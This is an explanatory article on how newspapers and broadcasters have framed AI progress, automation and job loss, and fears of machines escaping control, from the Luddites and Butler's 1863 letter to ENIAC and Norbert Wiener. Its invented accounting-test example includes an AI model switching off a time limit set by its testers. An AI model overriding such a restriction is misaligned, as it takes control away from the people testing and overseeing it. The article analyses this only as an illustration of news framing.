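# How the News Media Portray AI Progress and the Fear of Losing Control

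## What news frames are and how researchers measure them

In the early nineteenth century, newspapers printed alarms about machines taking people's work, and by the 1860s they were also printing speculation that machines might overtake their makers. Reporters covering artificial intelligence (AI) describe similar fears, that AI systems will replace skilled workers or reach a point where people can no longer correct, stop or direct them, which AI researchers call loss of control. They also describe how quickly these systems are improving. Coverage grew sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Most published measurements of this coverage concern newspapers, whose archives are easy to search. Evidence about television and radio comes mainly from particular programmes.

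### One result, three stories

An invented example shows what researchers look for in this coverage. Suppose a company tests a new AI model on 100 accounting tasks. The model completes 71 of them; the company's previous model, six months earlier, completed 48. Experienced accountants complete 93. In three of the 100 runs, the new model also switches off a time limit that the testers had set. Three reporters might begin like this:

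- *Progress:* "A new AI model has completed 71 of 100 accounting tasks, up from 48 six months ago, in the latest sign of how fast the technology is advancing."
- *Jobs:* "Accountants have a new rival: an AI model that can already handle 71 of 100 tasks from their working day."
- *Runaway:* "An AI model overrode a limit set by its own testers, its maker admitted on Tuesday, adding to fears that companies cannot control what they build."

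Every figure in these leads is correct. None of the three reporters mentions that the accountants scored 93.

Communication researchers call the difference between the leads framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing*, which researchers still cite, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what should happen next. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge and American support for the other side was the remedy. The runaway lead above includes three of these elements in one sentence. The problem is a disobedient program, the cause is a company that has built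 something it cannot govern, and the word "admitted" implies that the company is to blame. The reporter proposes no remedy, but Entman did not require one, since a frame in a given text may perform only some of the four functions.

To show how much wording can matter, Entman described an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent chose it. The experiment changed only the wording, but a news frame usually also changes which facts readers see, because the reporter decides what to print. A reader of the jobs lead, for example, cannot learn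 from it about the switched-off time limit.

Agenda-setting is a different kind of influence, in which heavy coverage of an issue can lead people to think it important, whatever angle the stories take. If every newspaper ran the accounting test on its front page for a week, readers might rank AI higher among national problems, whether they had read about progress or about runaway machines. *Impacting Public Policy*, a thesis reviewing three decades of agenda-setting research, concludes that news coverage may seldom influence policymakers by itself but sometimes influences them through public opinion.

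Many studies of AI coverage use a simpler category, the valence frame, which presents something as mainly beneficial or mainly harmful. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, used it to classify AI stories in three American newspapers and found a mostly cautious tone. Valence is easy to code and compare across years, but it leaves out a lot of detail. The jobs lead and the runaway lead both present AI as harmful, so a researcher who codes only valence would group them together, and a rise in "negative" coverage could reflect worry about unemployment, privacy or human extinction.

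### Where the runaway frame comes from

Researchers took the runaway frame from the study of nuclear power. In 1989 the American sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published an analysis of how television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear energy since 1945. They sorted the material into "interpretive packages", each made up of a central frame and the metaphors, catchphrases, historical examples and images that evoke it. The progress package, which dominated in the early decades, treated nuclear power as a matter of "society's commitment to technological development and economic growth" (Gamson and Modigliani, quoted in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, Del Pero's 2015 history of the Three Mile Island accident).

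*Framing Nuclearity* (Mažeikienė, Kasperiūnienė and Tandzegolskienė, 2021) lists several packages that later competed with it, including "soft paths" (choose gentler sources of energy), "not cost-effective", "devil's bargain" (the benefits are real, but so are the harms) and "runaway". In the runaway package, the technology has escaped, or will escape, its makers' control, and the stock image is Frankenstein's monster.

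The frame came to prominence in 1979. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, recounts how *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a secretive power company, reached cinemas shortly before the real accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reporters then had two interpretations ready: an unaccountable industry and a technology beyond human control. *Time* magazine evoked the whole frame with an ominous cover photograph of the plant and the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

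Nisbet cautions that people on any side of a dispute can use the same frame, so a frame should not be confused with a policy position. Conservatives in the United States used an economic frame to oppose action on climate change, and environmental groups later used it to promise jobs in clean energy. The runaway frame can also support opposing positions. One speaker can cite the danger of losing control as a reason to stop building powerful AI, while a company can cite the same danger as a reason for careful developers, itself included, to build it first.

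### How a content analysis works

Researchers measure how common a frame is through content analysis, in which they sort many news items by fixed rules and count the results. Vicsek and colleagues followed the usual order of steps.

The researchers first chose *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* for their reach and influence, then searched a newspaper database for articles indexed with AI as a main subject. For close reading they kept only articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. That left 208 articles, 100 of them from the *Journal*, a business paper. Because of these choices, the findings describe three elite dailies, weighted towards business news, and can't be generalised to tabloids or television.

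Vicsek and colleagues then wrote coding rules, which tell the people who read the articles what to record. Their coding sheet had 40 variables, including the kinds of benefit and cost in each article, the people it quoted, and whether it dealt with the past, the present or the future. Some rules that look minor have large effects. For example, they coded possible costs the same as certain ones unless the article called the outcome unlikely, so "AI could eliminate accountants" and "AI will eliminate accountants" would receive the same code. That rule is reasonable for studying whether articles mention costs at all, but poor for studying whether reporters overstate them.

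Three graduate students then learned the rules and practised on examples before coding the articles. To check that the students applied the rules consistently, the researchers had all three code the same subset of articles and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

The reason for using alpha instead of a plain percentage is that a percentage flatters coders when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks ten as containing the runaway frame, but they coincide on only four. They disagree about twelve articles and agree about 88, mostly because both left the box empty. An agreement rate of 88 percent sounds good, yet the two have barely found the same frame. Alpha corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

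$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the coders' observed disagreement, 0.12 in the example, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if they had assigned the same number of marks at random, about 0.18. Alpha is about 0.34. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.80 means that the coders disagreed one-fifth as often as chance would predict, which is much stricter than agreeing on 80 percent of the articles. For a frame this rare, they could disagree on at most three of the hundred articles and still reach 0.80. Researchers conventionally consider data reliable at 0.80 or above, and many accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Vicsek and colleagues reported scores "generally exceeding 0.80", so a few of the 40 variables may have scored lower.

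High agreement shows that coders interpret the rules in the same way, but not that the rules are good, and any flaws in the rules carry over into the final counts. Entman complained that coders often "tote up" positive and negative messages as if they all mattered equally. A front-page headline about extinction would then be canceled out by a reassuring sentence in the twentieth paragraph, which few readers reach.

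Software can do part of this work. Mažeikienė and colleagues wrote a program that searched four Lithuanian news sites for four keywords and collected 3,451 items on nuclear matters, far more than a few students could have gathered by hand. One keyword was "Chernobyl", and the television series of that name came out during the period studied, so the search returned coverage of the drama as well as of reactors. The researchers wanted both, but a team counting fears about nuclear safety would have had to separate them.

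Programs can also do the coding. The simplest ones count words from a list, which is quick, cheap and exactly repeatable but ignores context. They count "runaway" the same way in "runaway machine" and "runaway success", and they can't distinguish a warning from a joke about it. Language models can follow a written coding sheet and take account of context, but they can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of articles without any disagreement between coders to reveal it. Researchers therefore still need to check the results against a sample that people have coded by hand.

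### What a count of frames cannot show

Counting frames, by hand or by machine, cannot show whether the stories were accurate. Fifteen years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times (1994) noted that the name still suggested a near-holocaust, although nobody had died in the accident and an independent review found no convincing evidence of more cancer nearby in the following six years. A count of runaway frames in the 1979 coverage would be the same whether the accident had killed thousands or no one. The frame was partly accurate, because part of the reactor's core melted and the operators lost control for a time, but the catastrophe it led people to expect did not follow. To check a frame, researchers need to split it into separate claims and compare each with evidence from outside the news.

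Grist's *Nisbet on framing nuclear*, a post on an environmental news site, makes a related complaint about the whole method, calling discussions of frames "maddening" because they leave out the merits of the positions. That description is fair, and it is a reason to assess those merits as well. Frame analysis is still useful because it shows which claims readers were likely to encounter.

Counting frames also doesn't measure what readers came to believe. Entman wrote that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" its influence, because people interpret news through ideas they already hold, and may overlook a point the reporter stressed or seize on one buried near the end. Nisbet likewise describes audiences combining what they read with their own experience, party loyalties and conversations. To find out how a story affects beliefs, researchers need a survey or, better, an experiment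 that randomly assigns readers different versions.

### Hype and moral panic

Two terms for extreme coverage are common in arguments about AI, and researchers define both more strictly than people do in conversation. In everyday use, hype means exaggeration, but the word has a narrower meaning among sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about a technology affect what investors, governments and engineers do in the present. Following this tradition, Vicsek and colleagues call coverage hype only when it both raises very high expectations, through superlatives and talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and comes at a time of rising media attention.

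The rise is relative, so fifty articles a year can amount to hype if there were far fewer before. Whether coverage counts as hype can therefore depend on which earlier year a researcher picks for comparison. Vicsek and colleagues propose the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the total is also large. The definition does not specify whether the promises are true, so a technology could go through a period of hype and then fulfill them. Scholars disagree about whether the term covers fear. Researchers in the sociology of expectations usually reserve it for enthusiasm, while others include dystopian predictions. Under the narrower usage, a month of headlines about human extinction would not count as hype.

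A moral panic is public alarm, spread by media and campaigners, that is out of proportion to the actual threat. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in a 1972 book about mods and rockers, two youth groups whose seaside fights had set off a national outcry. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later turned it into a list of criteria, the decisive one being that public concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant. Invented or inflated statistics are one sign of this. Intense concern alone is not enough, since the threat may deserve it. The test therefore needs an independent estimate of the harm. Researchers can use police and hospital records to estimate the harm from a weekend of fighting on a beach, but no such records exist for future harm. Whether AI coverage is a moral panic depends largely on that missing estimate.

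### Three claims that stories merge

The invented accounting test also helps to separate three claims that news stories often mix together: that AI is improving fast, that it will replace skilled workers, and that it may escape human control.

The rise from 48 tasks to 71 in six months is direct evidence of fast improvement, at least on these tasks. Before generalising, a reporter would want to know whether other tests show the same pace and whether the company trained its model on similar problems.

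The same figures are much weaker evidence about jobs. Accountants also deal with clients, answer for errors and handle work the test didn't include. Whether employers replace them depends on prices, law and demand as well as ability, and hiring, pay and employment records would show whether it is happening. Conversely, a mediocre system that has stopped improving may still displace people if it is cheap enough.

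The finding relevant to control is that the model switched off its time limit in three runs; the score of 71 has almost no bearing on it. Those runs show that the model sometimes overrode a restriction in a test, but not why it did so or whether it would in ordinary use. They also don't show whether the testers could have stopped it, which is the question that loss of control refers to. A system doesn't need to be especially capable to escape its makers' control, and some simple computer worms have done so.

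The claims are connected, because faster progress could bring forward both the loss of jobs and the loss of control, and leave less time to prepare for either. A reporter who writes that AI is advancing so quickly that it will soon take people's jobs and escape their control may turn out to be right, but a chart of test scores supports only the claim that AI is advancing quickly.

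## Press alarms about machines and jobs, from the Luddites to the microchip

A newspaper can predict that a machine will ruin a particular trade or town, or that machines will leave a whole country short of work. Reporters often shift from one prediction to the other, although the evidence for each is different. In four large alarms since 1811, total employment either did not fall or eventually recovered, but many of the affected trades and towns did not recover.

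### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread to the wool finishers of Yorkshire and the cotton districts of Lancashire. Newspapers covered them mostly as crime and disorder, reporting the machines broken, the soldiers sent and the rewards offered. In 1812 Parliament made it a hanging offence to break a knitting machine.

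The *Nottingham Review*, a local weekly, did look for a motive. In December 1811 it reported that the knitters objected to employers using the machines to make shoddy goods, which would eventually destroy the trade. They did not object to the machines for being new. The prediction was about stocking-making, and the paper gave no timetable and did not suggest that work would run out across England.

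Modern historians largely agree with the *Review* about Nottingham. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) write in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that workers there cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation. In Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. The popular picture of the Luddites as people who expected machines to abolish work fits only Yorkshire, where well-organised wool croppers clearly set out to slow the machines down.

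Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence of large-scale technological unemployment in these decades. The machines could do only a few of the things people did, and the factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New industries followed, so a handloom weaver's child might become a telegraph operator.

Factories wiped out handloom weaving and home-based stocking knitting quite rapidly after 1815, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. Even for workers as a whole, the gains came slowly. By one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite, wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 percent above those of the 1780s. By many estimates, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

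### Idle hands, 1928 to 1940

On 26 February 1928, *The New York Times* published Evans Clark's article "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". Clark wrote that American industry was producing more while unemployment spread, and that "more and more the finger of suspicion points to the machine". History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* calls this overstated, since unemployment was only 4.2 percent. That's fair, but economists reconstructed that figure decades later. The United States had no regular count of the unemployed in 1928, so neither Clark nor his critics could look it up. Clark was making a claim about total employment at the time, not in some future year.

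*The New Republic* reached the same conclusion in an editorial of 8 February 1928, reprinted in *The new industrial revolution and wages*, which blamed much of the current unemployment on rising productivity rather than the business cycle. By November, Ebert (1928) was telling readers of the magazine *Labor Age*, in *Man vs Machine Enter the Mechanical Salesman*, that "technological unemployment has been invented as the phrase" for the new conditions.

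The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase famous two years later in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930). He defined it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He wrote that within his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. Within a hundred years, he expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times as high, and thought people might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

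Keynes's prediction of a short working week was more plausible than it now looks. Mokyr and colleagues note that the American factory week fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and that at the same rate of decline it would have reached 25.4 hours by 2015. So far, Keynes has been wrong to expect people to take so much of their new wealth as free time.

Newspapers were gloomier than Keynes. In March 1930 the Waikato Times' *Machinery & Unemployment* (1930) warned New Zealanders about total employment. It said that new industries had always absorbed displaced workers, but that "for the first time in history" this process might have ended in the United States. The Hokitika Guardian (1930) gave the same warning less than three weeks later, printing the same sentence and calling the thought ominous.

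Much of the evidence in circulation concerned single machines. In testimony that *Unemployment in the United States* records, the union leader William Green told congressmen that each new light-bulb machine "threw 992 men out of work". A figure like that says how much labour a machine saves, which is not the same as how many people lose their jobs, because cheaper bulbs also sell in greater numbers. What happens to jobs in an industry depends on both:

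$$\frac{\text{jobs after}}{\text{jobs before}} = \frac{\text{output after}/\text{output before}}{\text{output per worker after}/\text{output per worker before}}$$

The historian Amy Sue Bix collected cases of industries that gained jobs as they mechanized and of others that lost them. In extracts from her book published by the economics site Econlib, the president of the car workers' union reports that productivity in the industry rose 134 percent between 1923 and 1939, while production rose 212 percent. Those figures imply that jobs grew by about a third (3.12 / 2.34 = 1.33), and he put the actual growth at 30 percent. Cigar making lost at least 56,000 jobs between 1921 and 1935, as rolling machines arrived while people were smoking fewer cigars and the economy was shrinking.

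The Depression seemed to prove the alarmists right, as about a quarter of American workers had no job by 1933. Freethink's *Albert Einstein said automation caused the Great Depression. It didn’t* reproduces one headline, "Einstein Holds Machine Biggest Cause of Slump". President Roosevelt also worried about technological unemployment, and some people called for a "science holiday", according to an account of a briefing by Bix from the American Historical Association.

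Economists at the time disagreed. Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. Mokyr and colleagues recount that Edna Lonigan of the Department of Labor replied that "our present unemployment has little to do with machines". Meredith Givens, another researcher in Bix's account, attributed at most 10 to 15 percent of joblessness to machines replacing workers and most of the rest to machines standing idle.

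The next few years supported Lonigan and Givens. War orders brought American unemployment below 2 percent by 1944, even though factories had more machinery than ever. If machines had eliminated the demand for labour, government spending could not have restored it so quickly. Clark and the New Zealand papers had therefore been wrong about the total demand for labour, though they must have seemed right for ten years. *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (Bix, 2000) traces how business defended machinery during those years. By 1940, with war approaching, Americans were coming to see labour-saving machines as an advantage.

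The recovery did little for people who had lost their livelihoods. One cotton planter in Econlib's extracts bought tractors and then got rid of 130 of his 160 sharecropping families.

### The automation scare, 1955 to 1966

The word "automation" probably originated with D. S. Harder, Ford's vice president of production, who used it in 1946, according to Catalyst's *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (2022). By the mid-1950s, automation was a political issue. In Time's *The Full Measure*, Walter Reuther, head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did the job of 117 and warned of mass unemployment. Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, called such fears "just plain silly" and pointed to the telephone industry, where the number of operators had risen 79 percent in the 1940s despite the spread of dial phones. Neither example, one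 from a single assembly line and the other from a growing industry, could show what would happen to total employment in the country.

In 1957, Edward R. Murrow and Fred Friendly devoted an 84-minute film in their CBS television series *See It Now* to automation. The speakers ranged from a working man to the head of IBM, according to the catalogue entry for *Automation* (1957) at ACMI, an Australian museum of film and television. Their views fell between the extremes of automation as a menace and automation as a cure for everything. All of them called it inevitable, which left viewers to argue about how to adjust rather than whether to automate.

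A recession followed, and 5.4 million Americans were out of work when Time published *The Automation Jobless* in 1961. The article quoted mainly labour officials and academic experts. The labour director of Illinois thought most of his state's 315,000 unemployed were victims of automation. Elmer Holland, a Pennsylvania congressman, said the problem was less the worker who is fired than "the worker who is not hired". The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 but only 50 people in 1960. Even the telephone industry, Fairless's success story, had become a warning, because the Bell System's calls had risen 50 percent in ten years and its jobs only 10 percent.

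*Time* admitted that nobody had separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the slump, but then gave figures that mixed the two. It compared the car industry's 746,000 jobs in 1955, a boom year, with its 614,000 in November 1960, during a recession. It gave one sentence to the many businessmen who expected a healthy recovery to supply all the work needed. It ended with labour experts who thought this too optimistic and feared that the "hard core of permanently unemployed" would keep growing unless somebody acted. Their forecast covered the whole country and gave no date. It held up at first. *Time*'s own review of 1961 put unemployment close to 7 percent for most of the year, despite the recovery.

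In *Automation Anxiety*, Akst (2013) recalls that in 1963 *Life* photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic beside the 18 workers it could replace. The magazine also quoted a union official who expected 60 percent of his members to lose their jobs unless the work week was shortened. The reporters in a CBS television segment that year worried mainly about machines replacing reporters, according to Past Daily's *An Automated Life* (2024).

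The most sweeping forecast came in March 1964, in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson from a group of academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), argued that "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. It asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. *Advertising Age* printed the full memorandum, and Life's *Own the Machine* (1964) described the committee's members as "far-out thinkers" announcing an imminent job crisis.

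Johnson (1964) proposed the national commission on automation in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* on 9 March, thirteen days before the committee sent him the memorandum that people often say prompted it. By the time the commissioners reported, the mood had changed. The Detroit Free Press' *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* (1965) observed that the labour secretary had no meaningful statistics to show that automation created jobs, and his best-known opponent had none to show that it destroyed them. On the left, Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains* complained that *Look*, *Fortune* and *The New York Times* had all published glowing stories about the new technology within a few days of each other.

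The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in 1966. In an introduction, its chairman, Howard Bowen, calculated how fast output had to grow to keep unemployment from rising. Output per hour of work was growing by about 3 percent a year and the labour force by about 1.9 percent, so if hours stayed the same, output had to grow by about 5 percent a year. The Triple Revolution group had done nearly the same calculation. They thought the economy needed an extra $30 billion of output each year, about 5 percent of the American economy at the time.

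They disagreed about whether anyone could raise spending that fast. The Triple Revolution group thought the task was becoming harder every year. Bowen pointed out that tax cuts and other measures since early 1964 had already helped to bring unemployment down from 5.4 percent to about 4, and that the Vietnam War would probably lower it further. The commissioners rejected the idea that technology caused most unemployment, but accepted that it was "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers", in a passage Akst quotes. Though they disagreed with the group about the cause, they gave its remedy some support by recommending an income floor for families and public jobs for the long-term unemployed.

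### The 1964 forecast against the figures

The memorandum made one forecast specific enough to check. It said that if computers spread through the service industries as many experts expected, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector" in the coming years. According to the memorandum, private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". It added that black unemployment was unlikely to fall substantially.

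They also argued that the unemployment rate hid people who had given up looking for work. That's a good reason to count jobs as well as the unemployed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has annual averages for both:

| | 1964 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Private jobs outside farming | 48.7 million | 58.2 million |
| Unemployment, all workers | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment, white workers | 4.6% | 3.1% |
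| Unemployment, black and other non-white workers | 9.6% | 6.4% |

If private employers had kept adding jobs at the earlier pace of 200,000 in five years, they would have had about 48.9 million people on their payrolls in 1969. They had 58.2 million, having added 9.5 million, nearly fifty times as many as projected.

The comparison is a little unfair to the group, because "through its own efforts" seems to exclude jobs that depended on government orders, and the war brought many of those. But even subtracting a generous three million for them leaves 6.5 million new jobs. Choosing 1969, the peak of a boom, also makes the gain look larger. By 1971 unemployment was back near 6 percent, but private employers still had about 58 million people on their payrolls.

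The forecast about black workers was more accurate than the one about jobs. It was wrong as stated, because their unemployment rate fell by a third. But the memorandum had stressed the gap between black and white unemployment, and after five years of rapid hiring the black rate was still twice the white rate in 1969, as it had been in 1964.

Job totals also hide local losses. Bowen noted that coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it". In a New York radio discussion, WRVR's *Automation and employment* (1964), a speaker explained why such damage lasted: displaced farm workers moved to city slums, while displaced miners tended to stay in their own communities, where there was no other work.

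The sociologist Daniel Bell, who later sat on the commission, had described this outcome in 1956. He dismissed visions of unattended factories and a jobless population as "silly", but expected that many older workers might never find suitable jobs again and that pockets of the country would become "depressed areas". His forecast proved more accurate than the headlines, although the pockets were larger than he expected. Akst cites an estimate that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and 66 percent for those who had not finished high school. Automation can explain only part of that fall, because trade and other changes also contributed.

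### The microchip in Britain, 1978 to 1986

Britain's own alarm began on television at the end of the 1970s. On 31 March 1978 the BBC science series *Horizon* broadcast "Now the Chips Are Down", which introduced many viewers to the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip. The narrator said that because of these chips, children would grow up without jobs to go to, a forecast about employment as a whole within one generation. Clive Jenkins, the leader of a white-collar union, and his colleague Barrie Sherman made a similar case the next year in their book *The Collapse of Work*.

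James Callaghan's Labour government responded by trying to speed up the development and use of microchips, and the film about machines destroying work helped to make the case for this. Ministers set up a scheme to help manufacturers use microprocessors and put public money into Inmos, a new British chip company. They also planned a computing programme for schools, which Margaret Thatcher's government launched in 1980. Official advisers reasoned that Britain would lose more jobs if its competitors adopted chips first.

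Unemployment then rose from between 5 and 6 percent in 1978 to nearly 12 percent in 1984. The timing fits other causes better than the microchip. High interest rates and a strong pound hit British exporters from 1979, before most firms had installed many chips, and the worst losses came in old industries such as steel. Still, anyone who had believed the film could have taken the rise as confirmation, much as Clark's readers could in 1933. By the late 1980s more people had jobs than when the film was broadcast, and most of the children of 1978 had found work.

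Printing was one trade where the microchip eliminated jobs as alarmists had feared, and newspaper owners installed it themselves. American printers had already struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, partly over computerised typesetting. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his British national newspapers to a plant at Wapping, in east London, where journalists could type their stories directly into a computer. He dismissed more than 5,000 print workers who had gone on strike. Within a few years there was almost no work left for compositors, who had set newspaper type by hand and machine for generations.

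## Press accounts of thinking machines and runaway inventions, 1863 to 2008

The computers at Wapping did what Rupert Murdoch wanted, but for more than 160 years newspapers have also printed stories about the fear that machines will outdo the people who build them or stop obeying them. This fear is harder to check than a forecast about jobs, because most of the stories are about what an invention might do later.

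### A sheep farmer's letter, 1863

On 13 June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler, later a well-known novelist, was then a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand who had been reading Charles Darwin. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth, and answered that people were already building it.

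He argued that machines had developed, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the world's largest ship, far faster than plants or animals evolve. People kept the machines they found useful, much as natural selection preserves the fittest animals, so the watch might one day drive the clock to extinction. He wrote that engineers were also adding a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve machines as intellect serves people. Machines would eventually become superior, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

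Butler expected machines to take over without a revolt, as people came to depend on them and more people each day spent their lives tending them. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed, repair and build them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

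The letter is partly a joke, and Butler reworked the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). But he noticed the weak point in his own argument. People controlled the process as long as they decided which machines to copy, and he thought self-reproducing machines were a very remote prospect. He called the machines' supremacy "simply a question of time" without saying how much time, so no later event could prove him wrong. *The Press* was still proud of the letter in 1935, when it printed a retrospective that Papers Past preserves as *Darwin Among the Machines*.

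### The electronic brains of 1946

On 14 February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of an artillery shell that would have spent 30 seconds in the air. A person with a desk calculator needed three days to do the same calculation.

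The next day's *New York Herald Tribune* had the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Computes 100-Year Problem in 2 Hours", and the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* said the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein". In *ENIAC*, the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin (1995) examined such headlines to learn how the press had taught the public to think about computers. She used 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, found among the documents of a patent lawsuit. For most, she looked only at the headline and noted its nouns, adjectives and verbs. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer. The headlines presented the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

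Martin does not report how often each word appeared, and her examples are less one-sided than her argument. She prints eight headlines under "brain", five under "robot" and eleven under "calculator or computer", including the sober "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" from *The New York Times*. Lawyers' files are also not a random sample of the press, so we can't tell from her study what share of American papers preferred the word "brain".

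Several of the people who knew these machines best disliked the brain metaphor. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told *The Baltimore Sun* that ENIAC spared scientists long calculations and did not replace original thought. When *The Times* of London used the headline "An Electronic Brain", the physicist Douglas Hartree objected in a letter, which the paper printed, but British reporters kept using the metaphor. Institutions were less careful. The British government promised "a New Automatic Brain" in a press release about its next computer, and the American press conference on ENIAC was held partly to win public money for its successor.

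Martin argues that the headlines shaped what people believed for decades. Her evidence is four surveys, taken between 1963 and 1991, in which "a significant number" of people agreed, for example, that computers can think like human beings or that there is no limit to what computers can do. She gives no percentages. The earliest survey came 17 years after the headlines, and there is no survey from before 1946 to compare it with. In between, people had also seen many films, cartoons and advertisements about electronic brains. The surveys are consistent with her claim, but the results would be much the same if newspapers had merely repeated what everybody else was saying.

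Other sources suggest that the "electronic brain" metaphor also fed the older fear about jobs. According to a Penn State article, makers of business machines had to campaign publicly, including in testimony to Congress, against the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), about a quarter of respondents thought computers took more jobs than they created, and more than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent.

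Radio and television took up the subject too. Jones's *Brains, tortoises and octopuses* describes BBC radio programmes that discussed computers together with brain research and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the United States, CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the November 1952 presidential election. With few votes counted, it predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would win by 438 electoral votes to 93. The polls had pointed to a close race, so the people in charge held the forecast back. Eisenhower won by 442 to 89, and a spokesman for the computer's makers had to explain on air that they hadn't believed the forecast.

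### Norbert Wiener and the reply from IBM

Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, may have taken Butler's prediction more seriously than Butler did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, he argued that the new machines could learn, whereas Victorian machines had only had power. His example was a checkers program that reviewed its past games, changed the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and could beat the man who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

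Wiener worried most about speed, because a fast machine may finish its work before people understand what it is doing and can prevent a disaster. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. If a bottle factory's program simply maximised production, the owner might go bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A computer trained on war games might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

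Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces some newspaper coverage of his warnings, including the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". The headline was a poor summary, since the bottle factory's owner gets into trouble because his machine does what he told it to do.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". In another newspaper cutting, this reached the public as a finding by IBM's experts that electronic brains were no threat to man's world.

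Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument didn't depend on one. The bottle manufacturer is ruined by subsidiary intentions that follow logically from a badly chosen goal. The two men's real disagreement was over whether programmers would understand those intermediate steps in time. Samuel thought they would have to. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, reported his belief that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have. Samuel conceded one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought anybody building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He was too confident on this point, because engineers have since learned to train artificial neural networks whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

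Reporters kept asking Wiener whether machines would take control. In a February 1964 interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines would get the upper hand and whether "thinking robots" might take over the earth. He called that science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the computer. He doubted that machines would learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness", and most of his answers were about careless people.

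### The perceptron, 1958

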